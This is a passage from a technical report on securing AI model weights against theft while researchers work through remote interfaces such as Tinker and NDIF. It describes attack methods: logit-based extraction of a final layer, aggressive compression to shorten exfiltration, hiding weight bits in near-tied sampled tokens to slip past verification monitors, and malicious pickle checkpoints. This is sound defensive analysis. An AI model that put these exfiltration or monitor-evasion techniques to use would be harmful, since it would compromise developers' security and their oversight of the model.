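The checker can be small, but the design still needs a large compiler. XLA and LLVM, the compiler toolkit XLA uses for GPU code, run to millions of lines, mostly C++, and in this design they would process graphs that an attacker may have written. In 2022, TensorFlow's developers disclosed CVE-2022-23594, a flaw in code that converts TensorFlow graphs into MLIR, the compiler framework that StableHLO also uses. A malformed graph could crash the Python interpreter and, in some cases, cause reads or writes outside the intended memory. The developers found the flaw by fuzzing (running a program on many random or damaged inputs) and warned that there might be more.

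If the compiler ran in the weight process, a bug like this could give the attacker all the weights. Chiron doesn't solve this problem, because its trusted side includes Theano and a C compiler. It assumes that public, widely used tools contain no code meant to steal data, but that assumption doesn't cover accidental bugs that a hostile graph could exploit. Hunt and colleagues considered moving the tools into the sandbox and checking the machine code they produce. They left this for future work, partly because Native Client, the technique behind their sandbox, had slowed standard processor benchmarks by as much as 43%.

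Compiling for an accelerator requires only the graph and the tensor shapes, so the lab can compile on a machine that never holds weights, in a microVM that it discards after each job. The checker can also read the incoming graph into its own data structures and write a fresh copy for the compiler. This keeps malformed files from reaching the compiler and ensures that the checker and the compiler work on the same graph. A valid but unusual graph could still trigger a bug in the compiler's optimizer.

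An attacker who took over the isolated compiler couldn't read the weights there, but could change the program it sends to the weight process, so the lab has to check that program too. A validator like Honeycomb's could establish that the program reads and writes only its assigned buffers, although nobody has published one for TPUs or recent NVIDIA GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest recalculating a random sample of results on a separate processor and comparing them. That would expose a program that often returns wrong answers, but probably not one that leaks a weight once in a million steps.

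Even if the validator works, a malicious program can put weights into its permitted results. A malicious graph can do the same without any compiler bug, so an attacker gains little by exploiting the compiler as long as the limits on results are strict. The exception is results that the checker releases without limit because they don't depend on the weights in the graph. A corrupted compiler could produce a program that writes weights into these results. The weight process should compute them in a separate program that has no access to the weights, or count them against the same limit as the loss.

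## Research code that works on remotely held weights

Some researchers already work on models whose weights they never load. Their Python code runs on one machine and sends requests over a network to another that holds the weights. The two best-documented services that work this way, Tinker and the National Deep Inference Fabric, host open-weight models. Anyone permitted by the developer can download these models, so neither service has had to keep the weights secret from its users. The services are good evidence of how much research people can do this way and how long it takes, but weak evidence that the arrangement would prevent theft of the weights.

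### Tinker

Tinker is a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Thinking Machines announced it on 1 October 2025, according to Crouse (2025), *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product*. The user's script needs no GPU, and the models range from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' overview page, *Tinker*.

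Earlier training services, such as OpenAI's, accepted a dataset and ran a fixed algorithm on it. Tinker splits training into smaller calls, and the user writes the loop that connects them:

- `forward_backward` takes a batch of tokens and a loss function, and adds the resulting gradient to a running total on the server.
- `optim_step` updates the weights using that total.
- `sample` generates text from the current model.
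- `save_state` stores a checkpoint on the server and returns a path to it.

A `forward_backward` call returns the loss and the log probability that the model gave to each token. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page also mentions gradients in the result, but the company's *Tinker Documentation* lists only log probabilities and a summed loss for the built-in loss functions. A lab that copied the interface would have to make sure that gradients stayed on the server. Sampling returns the generated tokens and their log probabilities. On request, it also returns the log probabilities of the most likely alternatives at each position, and Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient* mentions a limit on the number of alternatives.

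Tinker doesn't change the model's original weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small adapter for each weight matrix:

W' = W + (α / r) · B · A

Here W is the original matrix, A and B are thin matrices that training adjusts, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 32, Tinker's default, A and B together hold 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. Since W is the same for everyone, one copy of the model can serve many users' adapters in the same batch.

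Users can download their adapters and merge them into the public model. An adapter is of little use without the original weights, but its values come from gradients computed with those weights. A lab would therefore keep adapters inside the boundary and give the script only the checkpoint's path.

Tinker's main form of isolation is that the user's Python normally never reaches the server. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, acknowledges that an insider could still try to hack the servers but argues that they are far easier to defend than scripts that hold the weights. A central service can also log every training run and sample, whereas a researcher with the weights can run the model unobserved. Redwood had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement.

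### Loss functions written by the user

A new loss function is the hardest of the common requests to handle this way, because it is the user's own code in the middle of a training step. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how Tinker keeps that code on the user's machine:

1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log probabilities.
2. The script computes its loss from them, along with the derivative of the loss with respect to each log probability.
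3. The script sends the derivatives to the server.
4. The server runs the forward pass again, this time with a loss equal to each log probability times its derivative, added up.

Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared log probabilities, and two tokens have log probabilities of −1 and −3. The loss is 10 and the derivatives are −2 and −6. The server then minimizes −2·ℓ₁ − 6·ℓ₂, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two log probabilities. By the chain rule, this has the same gradient with respect to the weights as the original loss, so the server doesn't need the original loss function.

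The second forward pass increases computation by half, and the whole operation can take up to three times as long because of how Tinker schedules work.

A newer, experimental option avoids the extra pass. According to Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, Tinker can trace the loss function with PyTorch's torch.fx and upload the result, so the server receives a list of tensor operations, much as in the graph designs for whole training steps. The function may use only PyTorch's tensor operations and Python's math module. It can't branch on a tensor's value or use tensors from outside the function, and it must return single numbers. Tinker appears to check these restrictions in the user's copy of the software, where an attacker could skip the check, so a lab would have to repeat it on the server.

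The traced function also runs separately on each training example, so a loss that compares two answers to the same question, as in preference training, would normally still need the slower method. Both methods give the loss only log probabilities, so a researcher couldn't use either to penalize a pattern in the model's activations.

### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Interpretability research needs those activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a Python library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a server that runs NNsight experiments. The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF.

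The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch inside a block that starts with a call to `trace`. NNsight records each operation in an intervention graph instead of running it. The graph can read and change any value that passes between the model's layers. When the block ends, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as JSON. The server runs the graph's operations at the right points in the model's computation and returns the values the researcher marked with `.save()`.

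In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed value while it completes "The truth is the", and the model outputs "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, and its graphs can include gradients, changed weights and training loops, so researchers can express much more with it than with Tinker's calls.

Several researchers share one copy of a model on NDIF, and the graph keeps their experiments from interfering with each other. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for inspecting models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs arbitrary code from the researcher next to the model, so sharing a model would be unsafe and each user needs a separate copy. Running code this way also leaves Garçon without the kind of boundary that protects weights.

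NDIF's rule against changing the shared weights also does little to keep them secret. Users work on a copy, which stops one user from damaging the model for others. But a copy reveals as much as the original, and the paper describes nothing that would stop a user from retrieving it with `.save()`. NDIF has little reason to prevent this, since it accepts users only if the model's provider has granted them access on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies with secret weights could adopt the system. These companies would need to add a checker for the graphs and a limit on what the system returns to users.

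The speed tests used activation patching, a standard experiment that copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the answer. On a machine with four H100s, NNsight took 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to patch 32 examples, about as fast as three rival libraries. NDIF removes the loading time because its models are already in memory. Communication with the server adds roughly the same delay for models of any size, and remote execution was faster than local execution for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

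Where the research code runs affects speed more when the code has to change activations partway through inference. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' machines and lets users edit activations only on their own computers. They ran plain inference at about the same speed over a 60 MB per second network. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it kept the activations on the server and returned only the measurements.

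### Running the researcher's code beside the weights

An outside auditor may want more freedom than a list of calls allows. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the auditor's code runs inside the protected area. The lab and the auditor first agree on the code. Attestation then proves to both that exactly this code ran, and controls on outgoing data limit what the auditor can take away. This suits an audit, where people can review one set of scripts in advance, but a researcher with forty variants a day would again have to wait for signing.

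Interpretability research in confidential mode is slow with current tools. The policy group Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs with vllm-lens, an interpretability library from the UK's AI Security Institute. Confidential mode made the run 33% slower, mostly because vllm-lens copies out activations with small Python functions called hooks. Hooks can't run inside recorded CUDA graphs, so confidential mode's delay applies to every kernel launch.

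Switching off the recordings slows the code more than encryption does. Without confidential mode, switching them off made one test take about 3.6 times as long, 1.589 seconds instead of 0.445. With the hooks and confidential mode on, the test took 2.168 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recordings for every layer that has no hook, which nobody had yet done. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the confidential computing service they used, but these figures don't favor it.

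### The time for one reinforcement learning step

Reinforcement learning crosses the boundary more often than other kinds of training, because the script has to score the model's answers between sampling and training. Suppose one step uses 1,024 answers of 4,096 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens in total, and every number takes up four bytes:

| Call | Sent to the server, per token | Returned, per token |
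|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | Only the prompts | Token and log probability: 8 bytes |
| Compute rewards in Python | Nothing | Nothing |
| Forward and backward pass | Input token, target token, old log probability, advantage: 16 bytes | New log probability: 4 bytes |
| Update weights, refresh the sampler | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The advantage measures how much better an answer did than expected. The total is 28 bytes per token, or 117 MB. The crossings take about 0.12 seconds inside a data centre, at 1 GB per second and a millisecond for each of the four calls, and 2.2 seconds over the internet, at 60 MB per second and 50 milliseconds per call.

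The rest of the step takes much longer than the crossings. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* uses a minute as an example of a normal sampling request. According to the company's example code, the GPUs that train the adapters work in shared cycles of about 10 seconds. Leaving out the rewards, a step would last about 70 seconds. By the formula for crossing time, the boundary adds 0.2% inside a data centre and 3% over the internet. Sampling takes 86% of the step, and it would take just as long if the script ran beside the weights.

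Poor scheduling can add far more time than the crossings do. If the script waits for the result of `forward_backward` before it requests the update, it misses the start of the next cycle, and one training step takes three cycles instead of one. That adds 20 seconds, or 29%. Sending both requests together avoids this delay. Computing a custom loss on the user's machine can add as much time. The fixed cycles exist because unrelated users share the GPUs, so a lab running its own service could give an urgent job dedicated GPUs.

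Computing rewards can also take minutes if it involves running a project's tests. Nous Research, which develops open models, connected its own reinforcement learning environments to Tinker and kept requesting new samples while the server trained. Its steps took less time on average than those of Tinker's standard loop, which used the same remote service.

For interpretability work, the amount of data transferred matters more than the number of calls. One layer's activations in the earlier example take 16 KB per token, compared with 4 bytes for a log probability, and downloading all 67 GB would take about 19 minutes at 60 MB per second.

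### Which research fits

Thinking Machines' product page, *Tinker*, collects examples of substantial work done through the service. Stanford researchers trained a 20-billion-parameter model to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, and monitoring accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.5% on 800 test questions. Mercor, which builds training environments for AI labs, used 60 reinforcement learning steps to raise the number of professional tasks that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved from 55 to 110 of 480. Axiom Math trained a system that writes formally verified proofs. The system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, four of them after the time limit.

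Thinking Machines chose these examples, so they don't show how many projects failed or went elsewhere. The customers reported many of the numbers. All the examples adapt an existing model.

MIT researchers invented a method in which a model learns from its own answers, guided by a teacher version of itself, and used Tinker for early prototypes. The method in their paper compares the two models' full probability distributions and updates the teacher as a running average of the student. Tinker's own recipe for it compares only the most likely tokens and keeps the teacher fixed. These simplifications are probably due to Tinker's interface, which returns a limited number of alternative tokens when sampling and has no call for averaging two sets of weights.

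| Research | Does it fit a remote interface? |
|---|---|
| Choosing, filtering and ordering training data | Yes |
| Reward functions and training environments | Yes |
| Losses computed from token probabilities | Yes, sometimes with an extra forward pass |
| Probing, patching and steering activations | Yes, if the server runs the calculation |
| Losses computed from activations | Not in Tinker; possible in an NNsight graph |
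| Methods that average or edit weights | Only with a call or graph for that operation |
| New optimizers | Not in Tinker; possible in a checked graph |
| New architectures | Mostly not |
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | Mostly not |
| New ways to spread a model over many accelerators | No |

The interface restricts research on optimizers, for example, because Tinker's `optim_step` only accepts settings for a fixed set of them. Thinking Machines' *What's new* announces a recent addition, Dimuon, which reached a lower loss in fewer steps than the standard AdamW in the company's fine-tuning tests. Customers can now choose Dimuon, but they couldn't have developed it through these calls. If they could submit a compiled graph of the training step, they could develop new optimizers and some new architectures. That wouldn't help with research on parallelism, meaning how the server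 divides the weights and moves them between accelerators.

The reliance on LoRA is easier to fix. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* documents a similar interface that can train all of a model's weights. Redwood Research notes that full training would give up the efficiency of batching many users' adapters together. A lab can host such a service itself. Moritz and Griggs built one, SkyRL tx, which they describe as an inference engine that can also run backward passes. It has a web server for requests, a database for the job queue, an engine that groups requests into batches, and workers that run the model. Only the workers need the weights, so a lab could keep the other three parts outside the boundary.

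### Development on stand-in weights

The main objection to remote interfaces is that they suit fine-tuning best, while frontier labs spend much of their effort on pretraining, the long first stage that creates a model from scratch. Pretraining researchers change optimizers, architectures and the code that spreads a model over thousands of accelerators, and the table shows that remote interfaces mostly don't support these changes.

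Redwood Research replies that much of this work doesn't need the valuable weights. It guesses that 90% of researchers who do fine-tuning at frontier developers now run their scripts on machines with access to weights, and that most machine learning research at these companies doesn't need that access. Pretraining research mostly uses small models. Performance engineers can usually work with an early checkpoint of a large model, saved before the model has learned much. Neither guess rests on a survey, but separating the kinds of work is useful whatever the exact shares.

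A lab could develop a new optimizer in three stages. The researcher first runs it on a small model with random weights, in a sandbox with its own GPU, to find crashes and measure speed. Next, the researcher trains small models from scratch to test whether they learn faster with it than with the old one. Only variants that beat the old optimizer go to a reviewer, who signs them for use on the real model. The reviewer might read three variants out of 200 tried.

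Stand-ins predict some results better than others. Multiplying two matrices takes the same time whether the numbers are random or trained, so random weights are good for tuning kernels and parallelism. They are less reliable for mixture-of-experts models, because an untrained model may route tokens to experts differently. They are even less reliable for quantization, because the rounding errors depend on the trained values. Redwood Research thinks quantization work may need the final weights.

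Scale is a more serious limit. An optimizer that beats the alternatives on a small model may do worse or become unstable on one a thousand times larger, and a bug in the communication code may appear only on the full cluster. The lab can test at full size with random weights, but this ties up the same expensive machines as a real run.

Early checkpoints reveal the architecture and contain some of the training that a thief would otherwise have to pay for. Redwood Research suggests that even a finished pretrained model might not be very dangerous if reinforcement learning supplies much of a system's ability. That is a weak reason to relax security, since a thief could do the reinforcement learning themselves. A lab should protect late pretraining checkpoints as carefully as the final model and use only very early ones as stand-ins for it.

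Some work will still need the real weights, such as diagnosing why a run became unstable after six weeks. Redwood Research argues that restricting access would be worthwhile even if 10% of researchers kept access, because security staff could watch those few more closely.

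## What the permitted outputs reveal

Tinker's calls and NNsight's graphs let researchers experiment on weights they never load, but every useful reply depends on those weights. Even in a perfect sandbox, a script that can request activations or logits (the model's raw scores for every possible next token) without limit can eventually reconstruct part of the model without exploiting a bug.

The total size of the replies limits how much an attacker can learn about the weights. A reply of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so stealing a terabyte of unpredictable weights requires receiving about a terabyte of replies. An attacker who can only choose the prompts learns much less than n bits about the weights from each reply, but one who writes the graph or has taken over the weight process can fill the whole reply with weights.

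### Bytes per output

The figures below are for a model with a trillion two-byte parameters, 8,192 numbers per token between layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

| Output | Size | Dependence on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 bytes per step | One number that summarizes the whole model |
| Twenty training metrics | 80 bytes per step | Similar; a norm of one layer reveals slightly more about that layer |
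| Sampled token | 4 bytes | Indirect, and partly random |
| Log probabilities of 20 likely tokens | 160 bytes per token, with the token numbers | Close to the final layer |
| All logits | 512 kB per token | The final activations multiplied by the last weight matrix |
| One layer's activations | 16 kB per token | The result of all the layers before it |
| Gradient of one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 34 MB | Gives the change in the weights directly |
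| Gradient of the whole model | 2 TB per step | The same, for every weight |

Losses are the safest of the permitted outputs. A run that reports one every two seconds sends out 173 kB a day, so even if malicious code replaced every loss with weight data, sending out a terabyte would take almost 16,000 years. A token is chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000, so it carries at most 17 bits.

Log probabilities are more useful to an attacker than tokens because they are exact numbers without the randomness of sampling. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), commercial APIs typically return them for at most 20 tokens at each position.

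### Recovering a layer through an API

Outsiders have recovered actual weights this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the whole final weight matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which is the number of values it passes between layers for each token, and estimated that extracting its final matrix would cost under $2,000.

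The attack works because the last step of a language model is a single matrix multiplication:

z = W · h

Here z is the vector of logits, h is the vector of final activations, and W is the final weight matrix. In the example model, z has 128,000 entries but h has only 8,192, so the logits vary in at most 8,192 independent directions, no matter how many prompts an attacker tries. The attacker can count those directions to find the model's width and use the directions themselves to recover W, up to a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs.

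In the example model, the stolen part, W, has about a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the total, and a thief couldn't run the model with it alone. The attack still matters for a research interface because an interpretability script might routinely receive every logit, while Carlini and colleagues had to work with what a public API returned.

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that providers have since removed the API queries that could be used to reconstruct major models' logits. It also proposes ways to hide a model's width, which is useful because the rest of the attack depends on the width. *From Models to Services* (2026) summarizes work by Finlayson and colleagues, who used the same limited number of directions to infer a model's width and to detect when a provider had updated the model.

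It is less clear how far such attacks can go. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) covers the theory of copying an entire model through queries, but for a class of models that generalizes hidden Markov models, which are far simpler than today's systems. An attacker can also train a cheaper model to imitate the answers, but the copy usually performs significantly worse than the original.

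### A hardware cap on outbound bandwidth

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting the total data that leaves a Weight Enclave. They call for hardware that restricts how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights takes too long even if nobody notices. They assume the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and say a lab needs other controls where this isn't true.

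The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the cap. At 1 MB per second, 1 TB takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 100 kB per second, it takes 116 days. The draft tells labs to set the cap according to the model's size and the attackers they expect, and lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

A sensible threshold depends on how quickly the lab can detect an intrusion and how long the model stays valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks over days or weeks that a response team may stop, and leaks so slow that the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it. By that standard, 11.6 days is short for an attacker who can stay hidden, and 116 days is a serious obstacle.

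The cap also has to apply to the combined output of every enclave that holds the weights. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each may send 1 MB per second, an attacker inside all of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full set in 28 hours.

### An interpretability team under the cap

A cap of 1 MB per second allows 86.4 GB a day, and 100 kB per second allows 8.64 GB. Suppose ten researchers each run forty experiments a day, and each experiment covers 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Whether their outputs fit under either cap depends on which outputs they request.

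| Reply to each experiment | Team's total per day | Share of 1 MB/s | Share of 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty averages | 64 kB | Almost none | Almost none |
| Average activations at each of 80 layers | 0.5 GB | 0.6% | 6% |
| One probe score per token | 6.6 GB | 8% | 76% |
| One layer's activations for every token | 27 TB | 310 times the cap | 3,100 times the cap |

The lower cap is therefore workable for a team that computes its statistics inside the enclave, but it rules out downloading activations to explore on another machine, as many researchers would prefer to do. Even at the higher cap, downloading one experiment's 67 GB of activations would take over 18 hours with nobody else using the link.

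Text generation can use up the allowance too. If 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens per second, at four bytes per token, they produce 2 MB per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest stripping out the model's reasoning before the text leaves the enclave. If reasoning made up nine tenths of the tokens, that would leave 200 kB per second. They also suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside could carry out.

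### Compressed and partial weights

The main weakness of a size-based cap is that a thief doesn't need the weights at full precision. Developers compress models to make them run faster, which limits how much compression they can use. But a thief can accept a much cruder copy and repair it later with more training.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2-1.5B. They compressed its parameters to an average of 1.15 bits each, then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original amount of training data. The restored model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, against 56.5% for the original. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

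Their claim of up to 100-fold compression with little degradation is weaker. The restored 1.5B model was worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 3.69 instead of 3.28. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the exam at 1.52 bits per parameter, although it got only a twentieth as much repair training. For Llama 3 70B, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. Nobody knows how much of a frontier model's ability would survive this compression.

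A lab should still plan for the 16-fold figure, which shortens the times considerably:

| Size of the copy | At 1 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| 62.5 GB, compressed 16-fold | 17 hours | 7.2 days |
| 10 GB, compressed 100-fold | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The cap would have to be about 6 kB per second, or 540 MB a day, to keep a thief who can compress the weights 16-fold from stealing them all within 116 days. The interpretability team's average activations would take up nearly all of that.

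Parts of a model can also be worth stealing. If a lab fine-tunes an open-weight model with low-rank adapters, a thief needs only the adapters. Someone who already has an earlier checkpoint may need only the changes since then, which could compress better than the full weights.

Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress by training them to be less regular, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%. A hidden watermark worked better. It records where and when a copy of the weights was in use, takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and survived fine-tuning. It can help a lab trace a stolen model but can't prevent the theft. Brown and colleagues didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

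### Budgets, aggregation and fixed shapes

A cap on the enclave's total output doesn't distinguish loss values from stolen weights, so a lab also needs limits on individual users. At 10 MB a day, one researcher's account would take 274 years to extract a terabyte of weights. An attacker who controlled 200 such accounts and compressed the weights 16-fold would take 31 days, so the lab has to keep the sum of the individual budgets acceptably low.

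Aggregation inside the boundary makes these budgets easier to work within, but a hostile graph can still output a weight labeled as an average. Rounding reduces how much each output can leak. A four-byte loss can carry 32 bits, while a loss rounded to three significant digits carries about 10, and few researchers would need the extra precision.

Fixed output shapes close a less obvious channel, the length of a reply. If a reply can be any length up to a million bytes, its length alone can carry about 20 bits. Its arrival time and the wording of an error message can also carry information. The weight process can declare the size of each reply before the graph runs, pad short replies, send them at regular intervals and use one generic error. Padding uses bandwidth, and waiting for the next interval slows the script. Microsoft's IOValve (2025) is an input and output sandbox for untrusted data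 processing, a related task.

### Checking tokens against the model

A compromised inference server can hide weights in ordinary-looking text. Wherever several next words would be plausible, it picks the one that encodes the next few bits of the weights. Filters that look for strange text won't catch this.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to check whether the model really produced the text. Language models choose tokens at random, but the randomness comes from a seed, so a trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. Their scheme has three steps:

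1. The API server logs each prompt, response and seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks responses at random and runs the model over each one in a single pass. This is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the text token by token.
3. It works out which token the seed should have produced at each position and flags unlikely differences.

Honest servers' outputs also differ slightly, because GPU rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. This can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In these experiments, about 2% of tokens were uncertain for this reason, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those tokens.

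On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that this leaves less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. For a 1 TB model with 1,000 GB of outgoing traffic a day, the minimum time to steal the weights rises from about one day to more than 200. The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The guarantee assumes that the verification server and the logs are secure, the attacker can't predict which responses the server will check, and no side channels exist.

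In a follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found the alarm hard to use. They set it to go off at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous. Within 250 responses it went off on at least 98% of honest streams for all four models they tested, and it missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed. The test is harsh because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. But Warr worked on both papers, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group.

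The new method checks each whole response for a mismatch where the leading tokens weren't nearly tied. It compares the rate of such responses with the rate in honest traffic and raises an alarm once enough evidence accumulates. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, provided the honest traffic used for calibration resembles later traffic. In tests, the method caught the attackers without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

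Attackers who know the seed can confine themselves to near-ties, and some escaped detection. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor didn't detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 responses, though it might have with more. At that rate and four bytes per token, 1,000 GB of daily traffic would carry about 0.95 GB of hidden data. A terabyte would take almost three years to leak, but a copy compressed 16-fold would take 66 days. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add that such slow leaks are still fast enough for small secrets. A 32-byte encryption key, for example, would need only about 8,500 tokens.

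Verification protects against a server that departs from its instructions, so it does little against hostile research code. If a script submits a graph that hides weights in its loss, the trusted server will run the same graph and get the same loss. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Here the lab has to rely on the checker and on limits on how many bytes leave.

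## Saving and loading checkpoints

Limits on replies protect the weights only while the weights stay in the weight process. Saving a checkpoint copies them to storage that many other jobs can reach. Developers need checkpoints because hardware failures regularly stop large training runs, and a run without a saved copy would have to start from the beginning. Evaluation, fine-tuning and serving jobs also load the model from these files.

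*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024) describes ByteDance's checkpointing system. A training checkpoint there holds the weights, the optimizer state, and small items such as the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the random number generator's state and the data loader's position. The weights and optimizer state account for nearly all of its size. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages (moments) for each parameter. If the weight and both moments are stored in 32-bit form, each parameter takes 12 bytes, so a trillion parameters take 12 TB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is also 12 bytes each.

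### From accelerator memory to storage

In sharded saving, each host writes only the shards of the model that its own accelerators hold, so no single machine has to hold all 12 TB. One process then writes an index of all the shards. The simplest version stops training until every shard is in storage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model, reports a pause of about 60 seconds per save.

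Asynchronous saving shortens the pause by copying the shard to host memory first and writing it to storage while training continues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the steps:

1. Between two training steps, the training process lists the tensors to save and starts copying them from the GPU into pinned buffers in host memory.
2. The next forward and backward passes run during the copy, because they don't change the weights.
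3. Before the optimizer updates anything, the training process waits until the copies have finished. Otherwise the checkpoint would mix old and new values.
4. A separate service on the same machine writes the buffers to storage.

Asynchronous saving cut Nemotron's pause to between 6 and 8 seconds, and further changes brought it below one second. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), another NVIDIA report, asynchronous saving every 30 minutes shortened the training run by 4% for a smaller model and 9% for a larger one. Few labs would give up that speedup, so they will keep making the copy in host memory.

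The plaintext copy in host memory matters because host memory is much easier to read than accelerator memory. A superuser can read it, as can a debugger running as the same user or an attacker who escapes from a neighbouring virtual machine through a bug in KVM. The plaintext can also stay there for minutes, mostly waiting for the network. In *Orbax*, Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026) timed Google's checkpointing library on a 405-billion-parameter model. The copy to host memory took 12.8 seconds and the background write took 173 seconds. With PyTorch's own library, these steps took 7.9 and 595 seconds.

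Beam's checkpoint service shares the pinned buffers with the training process, which avoids another copy. Reflection separated the two so that a hung file system can't freeze training. The service can read everything in the buffers and also connects to remote storage, so the split doesn't keep the weights secret. If a training job crashes, the service keeps running to finish writing, so plaintext weights can remain in host memory after the job has ended.

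A smaller buffer would expose less at any moment. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a trainer that at first passed tensors one at a time through a fixed-size shared buffer while a separate process uploaded them. Training had to wait when uploads fell behind, so the developers switched to copying everything at once, despite the higher memory use.

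Some jobs save checkpoints to the machine's own disk first because it is faster. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports that such a save takes about 70 seconds and that the job loses the checkpoint if the machine is replaced. The checkpoint can remain on the old disk, however. Beam's repair procedure sometimes ends with handing a faulty machine to the vendor, who would also receive that machine's share of the weights if the disk were unencrypted.

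Other jobs can read checkpoints from shared storage. Most storage systems encrypt files on disk but decrypt them for any account with read permission, so the encryption protects against a stolen drive but not against a compromised evaluation job with read access.

| Where the plaintext is | Accounts that can read it in an ordinary cluster |
|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The training job's user; a superuser on the host, through the driver |
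| Host memory during a save | The same two; the checkpoint service; other processes of those users that may debug them |
| Local disk | The job's user; a superuser; whoever receives the disk after a repair |
| Shared storage | Every account with read permission, usually including evaluation, fine-tuning and conversion jobs; storage administrators |
| Host memory at restart | As during a save |
| Evaluation and serving machines | The user of each job; a superuser on each machine |

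At restart the data flows the other way, from storage to host memory to the accelerators. In Beam, only some processes read the checkpoint, and they send the data to the rest. Orbax can do the same, mainly to reduce load on the storage system. In a secure design, fewer machines then need a key to decrypt the checkpoint, provided the lab encrypts the traffic between machines.

### Checkpoints that run code

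Saving a checkpoint exposes the weights to other programs, and loading one exposes the process that holds the weights to whoever wrote the file. For years, the usual checkpoint format let that person run code in the process when the file was loaded.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, torch.save and torch.load use pickle by default. Pickle is Python's built-in format for storing objects. It can store almost any Python object, which is convenient because a checkpoint often contains more than tensors. But a pickle file is a small program whose instructions can build lists and dictionaries, look up a function by name, and call it. An object's `__reduce__` method determines which function Python calls to rebuild that object. An attacker can choose a function that runs a shell command with the permissions of the process that loads the file.

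An attacker who has taken over a research account with write access to the checkpoint directory can replace a shard with a malicious pickle file. When the weight process loads that file after the next hardware failure, it runs the attacker's code alongside the weights. The sandbox around the research script doesn't prevent this because the weight process runs outside it. Python programs also pickle the messages they send between workers, which creates a similar problem for job orchestrators.

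PyTorch's `torch.load` function has an option called `weights_only`, the default since version 2.6, that replaces the normal pickle reader with a restricted one. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, when the file names a function or class, the restricted reader looks the name up in a list of tensor types and the functions that rebuild them instead of searching Python's modules. It also limits which kinds of object some instructions may change. Users can add classes they consider safe to the list, so a lab would have to freeze it in the weight process.

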